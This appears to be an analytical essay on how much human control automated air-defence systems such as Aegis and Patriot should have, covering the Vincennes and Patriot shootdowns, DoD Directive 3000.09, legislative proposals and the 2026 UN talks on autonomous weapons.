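The naval historian Norman Friedman is sometimes credited with the claim that Aegis would not have fired on Flight 655 if the crew had left it in automatic mode. Friedman wrote *Network-Centric Warfare* (2009), a history of naval command and control, but whether he made this claim is unconfirmed. Whether the claim is true depends on which rules the crew would have activated.

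In automatic mode, Aegis fires at tracks that meet criteria chosen in advance. Criteria describing a fast, low object approaching the ship, as an anti-ship missile usually is, would not have covered an airliner at about 12,000 feet flying at less than 400 knots. But Aegis might well have fired if the criteria had covered any approaching track marked as a presumed enemy, because an operator had given the airliner that label. The claim that Aegis would not have fired in automatic mode therefore assumes that the criteria were narrow or that the automatic mode did not use the crew's label.

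Contemporary accounts give some reason to doubt the second assumption. A military expert told the Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* that Aegis was entirely automatic except for identification, which people did "on a variety of factors". Aegis also had rules for identifying tracks automatically, so this description may be too simple. But if the automatic mode relied on identifications made by people, switching to it would have kept their mistake and removed the last chance to correct it.

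Two weeks after the shootdown, the physicist Zimmerman (1988) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Man in Loop Can Only Be as Flawless as Computers*. He wrote that the ship's computers had classified the Airbus as probably hostile and reported this to the captain. The inquiry later contradicted him, finding that an operator had applied the enemy label.

Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data alone. People who make the claim about automatic mode sometimes mean something close to this, but Fogarty was imagining a person with correct data, not a missile system that fires by itself.

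Even if the automatic mode would have spared Flight 655, this is weak evidence for automatic firing, because a system that never fired would also have spared it. To show that the automatic mode was better, the same criteria would also have to be tested against real attacks. Criteria narrow enough to exclude this airliner might also have excluded a fighter flying at the same height and speed.

### More automation or more operator control

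People who want more automation mainly cite speed. The US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the unpublished text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that the military's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a person is always involved in critical decisions. These statements can both be true because the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present.

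The trend is still towards more automation. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous and robotic systems to the whole US military, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports.

The argument from speed is stronger when missiles make up a larger share of the traffic. Suppose a system recognises 99 per cent of missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In a raid with 100 missiles and 100 friendly flights, it would produce an average of 99 correct missile labels and 0.01 wrong ones. If losing a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through are equally harmful, a supervisor's vetoes would help only if the supervisor were more than 9,900 times as likely to veto a wrong label as a correct one. Nobody could discriminate that well, so the crew should let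 the system fire. In a campaign like that of 2003, with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, the same system would produce about nine correct labels and four wrong ones, and the required ratio would be only about 2.2. This supports an automatic mode that commanders switch on for a raid, but not one they leave on when friendly flights far outnumber missiles.

Another argument for automation is that a weapon that can act alone keeps working when an enemy jams its communications. *Hands on the Trigger*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls this the best operational case for autonomy, but points out that nobody can then recall the weapon if it makes a mistake. People cut off from their commanders also make mistakes, as the Tehran operator did when he could not reach his command and fired anyway. Loss of communications is therefore a reason to restrict what a weapon or a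 crew may shoot at on its own.

Others want operators to have more control. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) recommends exercises in which an AI gives plausible but flawed advice, displays that show how uncertain the machine is, and clear authority for commanders to switch off a system that behaves erratically. It also recommends teams of testers with the power to block a system before it enters service. The exercises with flawed advice should teach operators to catch more mistakes, but they could also lead them to refuse more good advice. Trainers would have to measure both effects, because the value of the exercises depends on whether the rate of caught mistakes rises faster than the rate of refused good advice.

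Showing uncertainty has better support, because pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment made better use of advice when they could see the machine's confidence change. But a good display is not easy to design. The article's example, "92% confident with ±15% calibration error", gives a range that extends above 100 per cent, and an operator would have seconds to interpret it.

The article answers the argument from speed by saying that an accident can halt operations for much longer than thorough testing takes. The events of 2003 partly support this, since the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire after one shot down the F/A-18. But the article's main example of the danger from AI is an imagined near miss involving an allied convoy, which is not evidence of how often such errors happen.

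### Directive 3000.09

US policy leaves much of this dispute to commanders and officials. On 25 January 2023, the Department of Defense replaced the 2012 version of *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The new version mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires weapons to perform well under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise, direct or operate them to take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

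The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input, although an operator can override it. These categories correspond roughly to consent mode and veto mode, so a Patriot crew could move its battery from one category to the other by changing a setting. The match is imperfect because in consent mode Patriot's software proposes the target, and the operator may do no more than approve it.

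The Department of Defense requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided the systems target objects and not people. Aegis and Patriot would normally be exempt when they defend against missiles.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for repeating the phrase about appropriate levels of judgement without clarifying it. A flexible standard has some justification, since the calculation suggests that the best level of human involvement changes with the threat and the traffic. But without a test of what is appropriate, the standard cannot be used to show that any particular arrangement is inadequate. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the shot, which could count as an appropriate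 level of human judgement.

Even the basic terms are disputed. The Congressional Research Service writes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and that the United States is not known to have any. Yet Hawley (2017), in an essay for the research centre CNAS, wrote that Patriot had used "lethal autonomy" in combat, meaning lethal force with little direct human oversight. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and recommends updating the Pentagon's definitions without replacing them.

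CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a rapid revision could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked how the department would protect them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' judgement.

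A Senate committee approved a bill with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version gave the Pentagon more discretion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

### A legal minimum of human involvement

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. ARI argues that without a few seconds to take in the situation, an operator can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice, and that the rule would make full autonomy an exception that someone has to justify.

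Five seconds might help an operator who needs a moment to read good evidence on the screen. It would not have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had longer than that and still lacked a useful check. In the calculation, more time improves the ratio only if the operator can use it to get information the machine has not already used. The exclusion for time-critical defence would also probably have covered both Patriot shootdowns, because the operators believed that missiles were heading for them.

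ARI's other proposal fits the two cases better. It would require suppliers to document an AI system's testing and known failure modes before the Pentagon awards a contract for it. Such a document could have recorded the classification fault that testers had already found in Patriot, but this would have helped the Tornado crew only if the Army had passed the warning on or corrected the fault.

ARI thinks the need is more urgent now because older systems follow fixed rules that engineers can trace after an accident, while machine-learning systems can fail unpredictably in conditions outside their training data. That difference is real, but older systems were sometimes hard to understand too. Published accounts still disagree about what caused the false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

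### The charge that human control is already meaningless

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that a legal minimum for human control has to start from what operators can actually do, because air defence has already made that control much less meaningful. They say that modern systems now work too fast for operators to deliberate properly, and that armed forces have handed one task after another to machines, until a much smaller human role seems normal. Their evidence is a catalogue of automated features in 28 air-defence systems and a closer study of cases in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns.

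Bode and Watts chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often human control fails. A catalogue of features also shows what a system can do, but not how crews use it. The Vincennes is a particularly poor example of operators with too little to do, since its crew had a great deal of control and acted on false information.

Bode and Watts's conditions for meaningful control address this problem better than their general charge does. Operators need to understand how the system chooses targets, where it is weak, and what is happening around them. They also need to be able to question the machine's choice and abort an attack. The Vincennes crew misunderstood the situation, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was poorly placed to do any of these things except refuse to fire. A crew that met the conditions could at least begin to stop more wrong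 shots than right ones.

Meeting these conditions would not guarantee that the veto helped, because a well-informed crew might still refuse to fire at too many real missiles. Bode and Watts still want international law to make the conditions an absolute requirement. Read strictly, that requirement could forbid automatic mode in a raid that leaves no time to check the machine's output, even when that mode would save the most lives. Bode and Watts acknowledge that even stringent training has limits.

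Their claim about what now seems normal is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon's directive and ARI's proposal both make exceptions for time-critical defence, where operators have the least time to judge. An exception may be justified for interceptors aimed at incoming missiles, but in 2003 Patriot interceptors also hit two friendly aircraft.

### The UN talks

Bode and Watts addressed their recommendations to the UN talks on autonomous weapons held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A review conference of the convention ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop an international instrument within two years, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres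 had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, but the conference did not agree to negotiate one.

The convention decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a proposal. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding limits, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible, while campaigners saw the outcome as two more years of delay.

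The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It cited a General Assembly committee resolution, approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Systems like Patriot are meant to hit missiles and aircraft, so they would probably fall under the restrictions unless a state considered them unpredictable. The F/A-18 case suggests that predictability could be hard to judge, since the same kind of display had led to both the shootdown and nine successful engagements.

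### Accuracy and accountability

The seven states' proposal was aimed at machines that could kill "without human control or accountability", in CNA's words. Control and accountability are separate reasons for involving a person, and they can lead to different rules. The veto calculation covers only accuracy. A supervisor who approves everything does not change which aircraft the missiles hit, but could still be held accountable for the decision to fire.

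It would be unfair to hold someone responsible for a mistake they could not have detected, and doing so could also distract from whoever chose the criteria or the mode of fire. The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case arguably risked both.

Directive 3000.09 already places duties on people who authorise and direct the use of weapons, as well as on those who operate them. A commander can therefore be responsible for ordering automatic mode, and an official for approving a faulty classification rule, even if nobody has a final veto. A record of who made each choice and what they knew would be more useful for assigning responsibility than requiring approval from an operator who always gives it.

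Holding operators accountable can also make their decisions more or less accurate. If investigators punish only wrongful shots, operators have a reason to refuse more recommendations, including correct ones, while punishing only failures to fire at real missiles gives them a reason to approve more. Accountability helped the students in Skitka's study, but they had other information to check, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado largely lacked.
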